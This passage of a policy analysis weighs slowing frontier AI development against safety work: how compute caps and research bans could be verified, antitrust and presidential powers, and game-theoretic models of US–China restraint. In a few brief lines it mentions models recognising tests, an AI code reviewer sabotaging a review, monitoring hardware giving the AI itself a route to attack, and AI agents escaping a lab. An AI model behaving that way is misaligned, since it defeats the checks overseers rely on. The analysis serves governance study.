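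The harm per case may be rising too. If use grows fivefold and more capable models do ten times as much damage when they misbehave, safety work has to cut the misbehaviour rate fiftyfold to keep total harm steady. If slower development held the increase in damage per case to twofold, a tenfold cut would be enough. This is the strongest reason to think slowing down and safety work complement each other. The argument assumes that use would grow just as fast during the slowdown and that developers would get at least as much safety work done.

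### Data that would settle the question

Safety work seems better at reducing faults that researchers already understand, since developers can fix these in existing models. Slowing down works better against dangers that grow with capability, especially while monitoring is getting harder. It is less clear whether the two are substitutes or complements overall.

In principle, researchers could test whether slowing down or safety work prevents more incidents by comparing the number of incidents at two speeds of development and two levels of safety work. These figures are invented.

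| Speed of development | Incidents with little safety work | Incidents with a lot of safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100 | 50 |
| Slower, if the two are substitutes | 70 | 45 |
| Slower, if the two are complements | 90 | 10 |

If slowing down and safety work are substitutes, slowing down prevents 30 incidents at a company that does little safety work, but only 5 at one that does a lot. If they are complements, it prevents 10 at the first company and 40 at the second.

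Nobody can run this experiment on the whole industry, but companies could publish data that would help. They would need to count both incidents and tasks, separately for customers, internal research and testing, and record what the agents could access and how much harm they did. The reporting rules that IFP supports would reveal more incidents, but calculating an incident rate also requires the number of tasks.

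Outside testers could run the same private tests in the same environments on every generation of models, and check whether the models recognise that they are being tested. They could then compare companies that release new generations at different speeds but do similar amounts of safety work. If the slower companies' models misbehave no less, the extra time is probably not helping much.

It would also help to know how long developers take to fix a fault after finding it. If a fix takes two months and a new model generation takes six, a company can finish the fix before the next model arrives. If a generation takes one month, two more will have arrived by the time the fix is ready, and the fault may have changed.

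Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model until January provides a small test of slowing down. If that model misbehaves much less than researchers would expect from earlier Claude models, the extra time may have helped. But Anthropic is also increasing its safety work, so researchers could not separate the two effects using a single model. They would have a better chance if several companies delayed training for different lengths of time.

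## Whether anyone could check that a slowdown is being kept

If one company or country keeps to a limit while a rival secretly breaks it, the honest one falls behind and the rival may build the dangerous system anyway. Most supporters of a slowdown therefore want outsiders to be able to check compliance (verification). How hard this is depends on what an inspector has to see.

| Limit | What an inspector has to observe | What could go unseen |
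|---|---|---|
| Cap on the size of training runs | Where the chips are, and how much computation goes into each model | Undeclared chips, or one run spread over several sites |
| Compute shares | The purpose of nearly every job a company runs | Research recorded as something else |
| Waiting period before a model does AI research | Which model each internal job uses, and what for | Research that customers do with the model and pass back |
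| Capability ceiling or speed limit | Test results for every strong model, including internal ones | Models that nobody submits, or that recognise the test |
| Ban on certain research | What researchers and AI agents are working on | Small experiments and unwritten ideas |

### Records inside a company

Checking is easiest when the company has to cooperate. Under Larsen and Dean's proposal for compute shares, each company would keep a database of all its jobs. Each entry would record the chip-hours used, who started the job, and either the code and data (for research) or the model (for inference). If one job started another, the database would link them, so an auditor could trace an experiment back to its origin. Along with its published totals, the company would describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not counted as capabilities research.

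Some customers do not allow the company to keep their conversations, so the log would show the auditor how much text a model processed for them but not the text itself. Larsen and Dean concede that their basic method would not be robust enough once a real limit gave companies a strong reason to cheat. They want the figures to appear in financial disclosures, or in reports required by a law with serious penalties, so that chief executives have a reason to check their own staff.

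The other limits need much the same records. Lifland points out that to enforce a waiting period, auditors must confirm that no internal job uses a restricted model, distinguish internal work from customers' work, and account for all the company's compute. Even a safety gate needs such records, because someone has to check that a company that failed the standard has stopped.

IFP thinks a government may already be able to enforce limits at home through the threat of legal action, without new technology. This is plausible because a large secret project would need many employees to keep quiet, and a court could order the company to hand over its records. Embedded evaluators could also question the staff. None of this works on a rival country's companies without that country's consent.

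### Finding the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide international verification into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding existing ones, and monitoring the chips at known sites. They expect the search for existing chips to fail first as limits get tighter.

New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a data centre. If they could not track a factory's output, members of an agreement could halt production there.

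Existing chips are much harder to account for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has traced only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Its search for buildings covered only large sites and relied on public sources, so an intelligence agency could probably do better. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for.

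Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. This table combines the paper's findings with the time each site would need to complete two sizes of training run at full speed, though real runs take longer.

| Size in H100s | Power | Visible from outside | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling towers beside a fairly small building | 28 hours | 116 days |
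| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those of a hospital or supermarket | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive; it fits in a 12-metre container | 116 days | 32 years |

In one test, a program that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. The sample was very small, and Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their 10,000-chip figure rests on this single analysis. Electricity records are also limited, because a utility can see a 10 MW load, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a lot of power around the clock.

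How easily a cap can be checked therefore depends heavily on its level. Under the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP, a container of 100 chips could complete a banned run in about four months. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the same container would need decades. Published proposals set the cap anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A higher cap is easier to check but permits more capable models.

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the larger size would be difficult to hide. A site with 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in less than two weeks.

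### Checking what known chips are doing

The most reliable check is to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they have no power, but this also cuts off customers and ends the income from serving them. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a non-specialist's survey, David (in Somerville) (2026) writes that better verification tools would let the data centres turn back on.

IFP describes four kinds of tool. Meters outside the chips can record power use and other signals. Secure features inside the chips can report what code is running. Inspectors can rerun a sample of jobs to see whether the results match the company's records. A trusted AI system could read confidential files, report only whether the company broke the agreement, and then have its memory erased.

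Power meters can reveal training because it tends to draw more power than inference, with large peaks when thousands of chips work in step. Early evidence suggests that the two are easy to tell apart if the operator is honest, but nobody knows how well this works against an operator who disguises the pattern. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study gives a false-alarm rate. If meters wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 ordinary data centres, inspectors would have 200 false alarms to investigate.

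Spot checks, like tax audits, examine only a sample of records. If inspectors rerun a random share *f* of a company's jobs, and the company has falsified the records of *n* jobs, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*, assuming that a rerun always exposes a false record. Rerunning 1% of jobs would catch a company with 300 false records about 95% of the time, but one with ten false records only about 10% of the time. The method therefore suits large training runs, which inspectors can divide into many pieces, but it cannot detect jobs that the company never recorded.

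*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters and leaves a cluster, without relying on a processor that both sides trust. The recordings would provide raw evidence of how the chips were used, but inspectors would need other tools to decide whether that use was allowed.

Engineers are now building early versions of such systems. Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* that it is developing a pilot that reruns jobs on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted monitoring equipment to H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it and publishes both failures and successes. These tests are useful, but their conditions differ greatly from those in a 100,000-chip data centre controlled by a hostile government.

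### The Pause Button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" with three parts. Technical controls built into the hardware would limit what chips can do. Tracing would cover factory output, each chip's owner and location, and who rents large amounts of cloud computing. Regulation would add production quotas and export licences. For each part, an authority would set the rules, enforce them and check compliance, much as a tax system has a tax code, deductions from wages and audits.

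The technical controls differ greatly in how soon they could be ready and how well they would resist tampering.

| Control | How it works | Estimated research time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | A chip stops after a set amount of computation until an authority renews its licence | Under a year | Operators might alter the chip's built-in software or forge licences |
| Limits on connections | Chips can exchange data quickly only within a fixed group | Under a year | Developers are learning to train over slow connections |
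| Sealed supervisor processor | A second processor watches the AI chip and enforces agreed rules | Several years | Needs redesigned or modified hardware |
| Tamper-proof computation cap | The hardware stops at a fixed total | Several years | A developer could split a run into pieces |
| Model locking | Hardware encrypts a trained model so that it runs only on approved chips | One to five years | The original developer can still misuse the model |

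The controls that could be put in place soonest are also the easiest to defeat. Limits on connections are already becoming less effective, because Google DeepMind has shown that developers can train large models with about a hundredth of the bandwidth they once needed. Estimates of how long the controls would take to develop mostly date from 2024 and assume that someone is working on them. In August 2026, IFP still considered none of the technical tools mature.

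Al Ramiah and colleagues take encouragement from nuclear inspections, which uncovered undeclared Iranian facilities in the early 2000s. Inspectors also found discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in the 1990s, but North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and built weapons. AI is harder to inspect in one important way, because a finished training run leaves only files that its owner can copy or move, whereas nuclear work can leave traces of material that inspectors can sample.

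### Scher's 28 ways to check a research ban

Algorithmic research may need very few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers created around half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100s. Scher, the lead author of the draft treaty, knows of no method for reliably finding every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so researchers who want to improve a frontier model eventually need a bigger and more visible cluster.

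Scher lists 28 mechanisms that could give governments confidence that nobody is doing banned research. Eight are aimed at secret projects. They include whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers, international search warrants, sting operations and lie detection. Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves, such as existing AI companies. Auditors could work on site, AI systems could screen the code, several employees could sign statements that no banned work was under way, and inspectors could review research plans in advance. Five mechanisms monitor the use of declared chips, and three are meant to stop dangerous models, algorithms and data from being developed or spreading.

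Whistleblower channels, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements would be easy to introduce. Some have good precedents. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, although no country has ever done so.

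Monitoring the use of chips needs far more research. Several other ideas also have known weaknesses:

- An AI that reviews code might be tricked, or might itself sabotage the review.
- Capability tests cannot put an upper limit on what a model can do, so they can only suggest where to investigate.
- Restricting chips to approved models resembles the copy protection on films and software, which has a poor record.
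- Scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening.

Scher says some mechanisms may prove undesirable, but gives no fixed list of ones to reject. Without strong safeguards, governments could use them to repress opponents, suppress legitimate research or extend surveillance. That danger seems greatest for monitoring software on researchers' computers, secured workplaces and review before publication, while whistleblower channels carry little of it.

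Scher thinks one of the most valuable checks would be reviewing the code of training runs on large monitored clusters. A secret group might invent a better algorithm on a few chips, but it would have trouble using it at scale if inspectors checked all those clusters for unfamiliar methods. The reviews would not stop a group with its own large hidden cluster.

A slowdown is also easier to verify for now because only a small number of people can do frontier research. Scher estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of them, few enough for governments to monitor, and guesses that criminalizing the research would cut the total effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, a figure Scher calls speculative. Once AI systems can do the research, a secret project will need chips and a copy of a capable model but very few people, so there may be nobody to interview or to blow the whistle.

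### Whether the window is closing

Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI if they wait. *The Closing Window* describes 15 ways this could happen, and rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible. The worst group includes the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model and continued progress in algorithms, since nobody can make a published method secret again. A government's refusal to accept inspections is reversible, at least in principle.

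Barnett's claim that the window is already closing relies on four trends.

- AI chips are spreading through smuggling and legal sales. Most are still in American data centres, but the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly.
- Developers are getting better at training one model across scattered sites. Both frontier companies and smaller groups continue to publish research on how to do it.
- Companies are racing to automate AI research, which would make restrictions on human researchers much less effective. The evidence includes Anthropic's own account of its progress.
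- Models are becoming more capable and could soon be catastrophically dangerous. For the timing, Barnett relies on a 2025 forecast by Kokotajlo and colleagues.

Good evidence supports the first three trends, while the fourth depends more on judgement. None of them shows how close governments are to losing control. Barnett admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and therefore recommends acting early. A sceptic can object that, without a measurable threshold, the same argument would justify acting at any time.

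Barnett's best reply is that the first steps would be a small burden compared with a halt. Governments could locate existing chips, require new ones to report their location, and limit exports of chip-making machines so that production stays concentrated. They could also encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips, which would make chips easier to track but give the big cloud companies more power over everyone else. Delaying these steps would give AI companies time to gain political influence.

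### A verification consortium and a test data centre

IFP counts barely 50 people worldwide working on the technical side of AI verification. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to lead an AI Verification Consortium with industry and philanthropic funders. The consortium would decide which claims inspectors most need to check, set deadlines for the tools and pay teams to build them.

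Researchers also need hardware they are allowed to break. One advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and a good test cluster tens of millions. IFP would ask AI companies and cloud providers to donate equipment.

The plan includes a contest in which each team would get a small cluster and sign mock agreements with the others, such as a promise to run only inference. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement without being caught, or for proving that another team had broken one. IFP accepts that no contest could match the skill of a major intelligence agency, but this one would expose weak verification tools before anyone relied on them.

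The consortium would then coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data centre. This pilot would combine the separate tools in one design and test whether they could monitor real AI work at a reasonable cost while intelligence agencies tried to evade them. IFP expects the pilot to take several attempts. Foreign governments might distrust tools the United States helped design, but IFP thinks speed matters more than winning their support at the start.

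Verification can also make a data centre less secure, because some monitoring equipment gives spies, dishonest employees or the AI itself another way to attack the system. For this reason, IFP would build a separate site for the most sensitive models. IFP also doubts that every rule can be checked. For example, it may be impossible in principle to verify that a company uses reinforcement learning only to improve alignment.

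### What inspectors could check today

Within one country, a government could already check a cap on large training runs, a limit on the share of compute used for research, or a waiting period, if the law gave auditors full access and punished false reports. Auditors would see trade secrets, but they would be subject to the same courts as the company. The government could be much less confident in its checks if the limit allowed only a very small share for research. A research ban would be even harder to check, although interviews and code reviews could catch open violations.

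Inspectors could already confirm that a rival country's large declared data centres were switched off. Satellites and intelligence agencies would probably find most undeclared sites with more than 10,000 chips, unless the owner had worked hard to hide them. The two sides could allow some inference and training to continue if both accepted resident inspectors with access to the code and the chips. But each would then have to show its most valuable technology to its main competitor, and inspecting military sites would be even more sensitive.

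Rivals cannot yet check each other's compute shares or waiting periods without exposing secrets. They also have no reliable way to enforce the draft treaty's 10^24 limit against small hidden clusters, or to detect AI systems doing research in those clusters. So for now, the United States and China could check a shutdown of large data centres more easily than a moderate slowdown. IFP warns that without better tools, pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing".

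## Whether rival companies and countries would slow down too

Inspectors can enforce a limit only if rivals have agreed to it or a government has imposed it. A company that slows down alone may lose its customers and influence to a competitor that builds the same system a few months later. Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Companies also face heavy financial pressure to continue, since Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI.

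### What a company can do with a lead

A company that is three months ahead of its nearest rival can spend about three months on safety before the rival catches up. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". The company can do this without anyone else's agreement and without creating a new authority that could abuse its power. But the time available is limited to the length of the lead, which may be very short if every company is racing to build a lead it can burn later.

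A company can also drop out of the race and accept falling behind. It might do so because it refuses to risk destroying humanity even if someone else will take the same risk, or because it wants to follow the policy it wishes everyone would follow. It could then put more of its resources into safety research and publish the results for the companies still racing, though how dangerous those companies are would still depend on their own choices.

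Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down or pause if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This promise requires little of Anthropic as long as no other developer makes it. If every leading developer made it, the result would be a real pause, but it would closely resemble an agreement between competitors.

### How antitrust law treats an agreement to slow down

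Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits for competition against their harms. They condemn a few kinds "per se", meaning without considering the reasons for them. An agreement to limit output is a standard example, and companies that pause together are agreeing not to develop or release products.

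The legal risk depends on the design. Felstead compares several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities triggers a pause on similar models at other companies.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who triggers the pauses | Uncertain, because one company's failed test still holds back the others |
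| The companies sign a joint agreement to pause | High, because a court could treat it as illegal per se |
| A law requires every company to pause | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

For a pause to work, rivals need firm commitments, notice of one another's failed tests, and penalties for anyone who defects. A plaintiff could use all of these as evidence of an illegal agreement.

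Courts may not accept safety as an antitrust defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) is a somewhat better precedent for AI companies, although the NCAA lost. The Court said that output limits are ordinarily illegal per se, but it applied the rule of reason to college football because teams cannot play without some common rules.

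A company might persuade a court that the danger from frontier AI is different in kind, but its lawyers would still have to warn it about years of litigation, triple damages and class actions. State attorneys general could sue even if the federal government had promised not to.

There is little federal guidance on how competitors may collaborate. The antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines in December 2024 and have since asked for comments on a replacement, according to the American Action Forum. Anthropic has asked for more clarity. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a 2025 safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic that covered only publicly released models. Antitrust worries may explain that limit, but the companies also had commercial reasons to keep unreleased models from each other. The Justice Department's antitrust chief told Semafor, in *DOJ antitrust chief wants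 US to be AI giant*, that he was open to "creative solutions", while David Sacks has rejected an antitrust exemption outright.

Companies can avoid most of these problems by asking for a law. American courts generally protect competitors who lobby the government together, even for rules that would reduce competition. The employees' statement and Amodei's proposals for legislation therefore carry much less legal risk than a private agreement would.

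### Laws a president could already use

If Congress did nothing, a president who wanted to slow AI development would probably look first at the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) examines the act's powers in response to a threat by Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, to use it to make Anthropic supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms.

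The government often uses the act to move its own orders to the front of a supplier's queue, which would do little to slow research. A second power lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary for national defence. The government used it to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War. A president might argue that it also covers AI chips and data centres. On that reading, it would be the nearest existing equivalent to a compute cap.

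But presidents have hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War, so nobody knows how much it allows. Rozenshtein notes that courts are sceptical when the government claims vast powers based on ambiguous wording. A president would also have to explain why national defence required American companies to stop improving a technology that the Pentagon wants to buy.

Even compulsory testing may exceed what the act allows. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, find no clear basis in the act for making companies submit their models for review. They favour voluntary testing shortly before release. A paper from the Mercatus Center similarly argues that parts of President Biden's 2023 order on AI exceeded the authority the act grants.

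The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is the other obvious candidate. It lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat restrict transactions involving foreign countries or their nationals. This could support limits on foreign customers' access to American models or computing power, but the act is poorly suited to restricting an American company that trains a model at home. The Supreme Court has also struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, which relied on the act.

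Legal experts disagree about how useful these laws are. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memo from the Institute for Law & AI, lists the Defense Production Act, the emergency powers act and export regulations among the most promising, but concludes that a robust system of oversight would almost certainly need new legislation. Ball and Frazier dismiss the emergency powers act as a basis for reviewing models.

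The First Amendment also limits what the US government can restrict. In a 2025 legal analysis, Alex Mark and Aaron Scher conclude that it probably protects a model's algorithms, though not its trained parameters. They consider a government order making AI research secret to be a "prior restraint", a ban on speech before publication, which American courts rarely allow. A limit on chips should be easier to defend than the research ban in the draft treaty, because it restricts equipment rather than ideas.

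Most of the Defense Production Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the date to 11 December. The funding bill containing the extension became law in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Another bill would extend the act by five years and change some of its powers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

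The Defense Production Act's section on voluntary agreements has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. It gives companies a legal defence against antitrust claims when they make agreements that help national defence, with the president's approval. The attorney general must first find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. This may be the best existing route to a lawful agreement between AI companies, but it depends on the administration wanting one.

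### Carlsmith's two-country game

A domestic law can bind American companies, but no authority can impose a limit on both the United States and China. A joint slowdown therefore requires each government to prefer restraint, at least when the other holds back too. Carlsmith uses a simple example to show that both could have this preference.

Suppose a country thinks there is a 50% chance of human extinction if it alone rushes to build superintelligence, and a 60% chance if only its rival does. It puts the chance at 10% if neither rushes. The rival makes the same estimates with the roles reversed, because each country trusts its own safety work more than the other's.

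The country's best choice also depends on how much it dislikes a future led by its rival. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a good future led by the country is worth 100, and a good future led by the rival is worth *V*. Assume also that mutual restraint produces a future worth halfway between 100 and *V*, and that each country is equally likely to win if both rush.

| What happens | Chance of extinction | Expected value if *V* = 80 | Expected value if *V* = 5 |
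|---|---|---|---|
| Neither rushes | 10% | 81 | 47 |
| Only this country rushes | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| Both rush | 55% | 41 | 26 |
| Only the rival rushes | 60% | 32 | 2 |

When *V* is 80, the country does better by copying its rival. If the rival holds back, restraint is worth 81 and rushing 50. If the rival rushes, rushing is worth 41 and restraint 32. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Mutual restraint and mutual rushing are both stable, so each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A government that announces that its rival will never hold back may therefore lead the rival to rush.

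When *V* is 5, a country does better by rushing whatever its rival does. It scores 50 instead of 47 if the rival holds back, and 26 instead of 2 if the rival rushes. Both countries would still rather hold back together than race. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise alone cannot solve it, because each side gains by breaking the promise.

The game stops being a stag hunt when *V* falls below about 11, the point at which 0.9 × (100 + *V*)/2 equals 50. A government would have to consider its rival's victory nearly as bad as extinction before it wanted to rush against a rival that was holding back. But this threshold depends heavily on the risk. If rushing alone carried a 20% chance of extinction instead of 50%, the game would be a stag hunt only if *V* were above 78.

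Restraint can even be a country's best choice whatever its rival does. With *V* at 80, this is true if both countries racing at once would raise the chance of extinction above 64%, perhaps because each country's safety work could fail separately.

A government that sees no risk of extinction has nothing to gain from a mutual slowdown. Trump has called the danger a hoax, so his administration's incentives may not match either game. For now, persuading governments that the risk is real may matter more than designing penalties for cheating.

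### How a paused leader can stay ahead

Even if both governments want restraint, each needs time to respond if the other cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower improves through its own research and by learning from the leader. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it.

Suppose the leader pauses when it is 60 points ahead on some scale of capability. The follower is initially gaining ten points a month, two from its own research and eight from the leader. Those eight points shrink in proportion to the gap, so when the gap is down to 30 points, the follower gets only four points a month from the leader and gains six in total. It needs about 12 months to catch up, compared with six if it had kept its initial speed.

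In general, if the follower gains *a* points a month by itself and learns a fraction *δ* of the gap *G* each month, the catch-up time is:

*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)

In the example, *a* is 2, *G* is 60 and *δ* is 8/60. The formula uses constant research speeds. Gan's full model also includes growing compute and AI's contribution to AI research.

In this model, a 12-month pause by the leader alone reduces the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29% if safety research continues during the pause. However, Gan assumes that the danger from both countries ends when one of them reaches the final level of capability. If the follower's AI remains dangerous after that, the pause reduces the risk only from 99% to 94%.

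The model also shows that two of the rules the AI Futures Project proposed increase global risk if the follower keeps racing. A monthly risk ceiling increases it from 80% to 97%, and a waiting period before models do AI research increases it to 87%. Both rules slow the leader most when AI is most dangerous, which lets the follower catch up at that point. A rule that reserves 5% of compute for capabilities and 25% for safety reduces the risk to 41%. These percentages come from one invented scenario, but they show that the best rule for a single country may be a bad one when its rival ignores it.

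### Why Gan's agreement lasts until month 18.9

A joint pause can last longer than one by the leader alone, because the follower stops too. In Gan's model, a 12-month joint pause leaves a 27% risk of catastrophe, only slightly lower than the risk after a pause by the leader alone. A 24-month joint pause leaves a 7% risk, again assuming that the danger ends when one country reaches the final level.

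But both countries keep adding chips during the pause. If the follower starts cheating after a year, it has far more compute than at the beginning and can catch up faster, so the leader has less time to discover the cheating and restart its own programme.

Gan gives each country the same values. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5, and a race is worth 1.0. Cheating is worth 3.2 if the rival does not discover it in time to respond, and 1.0 if the rival does, because the race resumes. Once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32%, cheating is worth no more on average than keeping the agreement, because 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is about 2.5.

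As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep that 32% chance, and faster inspection costs more. An agreement is worth 1.5 more than a race to each country, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring.

| Month of the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Monitoring cost per country | Agreement still worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
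| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

At month 18.9, the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months, which brings the cost to 1.5. After that, each country would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. Under Plan A, by comparison, the pause would last five years.

### The assumptions behind the number

Month 18.9 comes from one worked example. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, that the planned pause lasts 36 months, and that a country can restart immediately after discovering cheating. Gan also sets a fixed 12-month period in which the follower could catch the leader cheating. Changing just one assumption can move the date a long way.

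| Changed assumption | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader could also cheat faster as its compute grows | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | It never starts |
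| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |

Gan acknowledges that no evidence supports the values of the outcomes. Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, and that even a temporary lead is decisive. If a country instead had to reach the final level first to win, the follower would gain nothing by cheating in this example, because the leader would restart and still finish first.

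Monitoring that deters cheating may also fail to stop a government that cheats anyway. With the minimum level of monitoring, that government would still have a 68% chance of success. A government that feared an irrational or desperate rival would want much better inspections, which would make the agreement too expensive sooner.

Whether cheating is tempting depends most on the assumed risk of catastrophe, which Gan's game sets at 20% for a country that cheats. With Carlsmith's 50%, successful cheating would be worth only 1.7, less than the 2.5 from keeping the agreement. At any risk above 34%, cheating would be worth less than complying, even if it succeeded. Each country would still want to know that the other had stopped, but neither would need the threat of discovery to keep the agreement.

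High risk can also weaken an agreement. When Gan uses the AI Futures Project's figures for the danger of a race, the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. At first, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart if the other country cheats isn't believable. Safety research later makes the threat believable. The two results differ because the first changes only the danger of one country cheating, while the second also makes a race between both countries much more dangerous.

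### China's response

TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* (2026) reports that Beijing dismissed the American companies' appeals in September as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt global AI governance and "serve no one's interests".

This was a response to an essay in which Amodei described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger to the world. China had little reason to welcome a slowdown that an American executive presented partly as a way to keep China behind. Guo's statement leaves open whether Beijing would accept equal limits, which Washington has not offered. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that he wanted to keep America's lead.

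The US and Chinese governments have made a narrow agreement on AI before. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But neither country had to give up anything it wanted, and nobody can easily check whether they comply.

An incident hotline is another modest step. If AI agents escaped from a Chinese laboratory and attacked American networks, Beijing could call before Washington retaliated and explain that the attack was an accident. The hotline could also help the two sides deal with false alarms, which Gan's model leaves out. It would not show whether either country had stopped training, and it works only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

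The AI Futures Project thinks an American slowdown might encourage China to slow down too, since China also wants AI to be safe. If China did not, the United States could speed up again before losing its lead. This argument is reasonable for a short slowdown with a planned exit but weaker for a long one, because Congress or a new president might react too late.

### Export controls

American export controls limit which AI chips and chip-making machines Chinese companies can buy. They can give the United States more time to pause. In Gan's model, the follower takes 12 months to catch up with the leader. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity extends this to 13.3 months, and slowing its own research by a quarter extends it to 13.5. Halving what it learns from the leader extends it the most, to 14.9 months.

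These changes are not equally difficult, so the figures do not prove that security is a better investment than chip controls. For small changes from a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, the two are about equally useful. Cutting the follower's own research by 10% adds about 0.6 months, and so does cutting what it learns by 10%. Smuggling also weakens chip controls, as Barnett has pointed out.

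Controls may make an agreement less attractive to China. Gan's main example assumes that a race would leave each country with half the control over AI. If the leader expected 55%, the follower would have less to gain from cooperating, and the agreement would fail after month 10.8 instead of 18.9. The United States might therefore have to offer China something in return, such as easier access to chips at inspected sites.

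### How far behind open-weight models are

A slowdown among developers of closed models has less effect if a freely downloadable (open-weight) model is close behind. According to Axios, China's open-weight models are closing the gap. The AI Futures Project estimated in August that the United States was four to eight months ahead of China overall. In October, Epoch AI put the gap between open-weight and closed models in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

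The gap to the companies' internal models is probably larger than the gap to their released ones. On Anthropic's own index, its unreleased November model was about two to five months ahead of its best released model, depending on which recent rate of progress is used.

For a safety slowdown, the gap between open-weight and closed models in dangerous abilities matters more than the average gap across all abilities. If open-weight models are six months behind in hacking, defenders have about six months to repair the flaws that a new closed model can find. After that, a pause in America would not stop people from running the open model, and nobody can recall it.

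### Whether slowing American companies slows their imitators

The AI Futures Project argues that pacing in the United States would also slow China. Chinese companies train their models on answers from stronger American models, a method called distillation, and use algorithms that Americans discovered. They may also steal models. If American companies stopped advancing, Chinese companies would have less to copy. The group estimates that China would therefore need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, even though the American lead is now only four to eight months.

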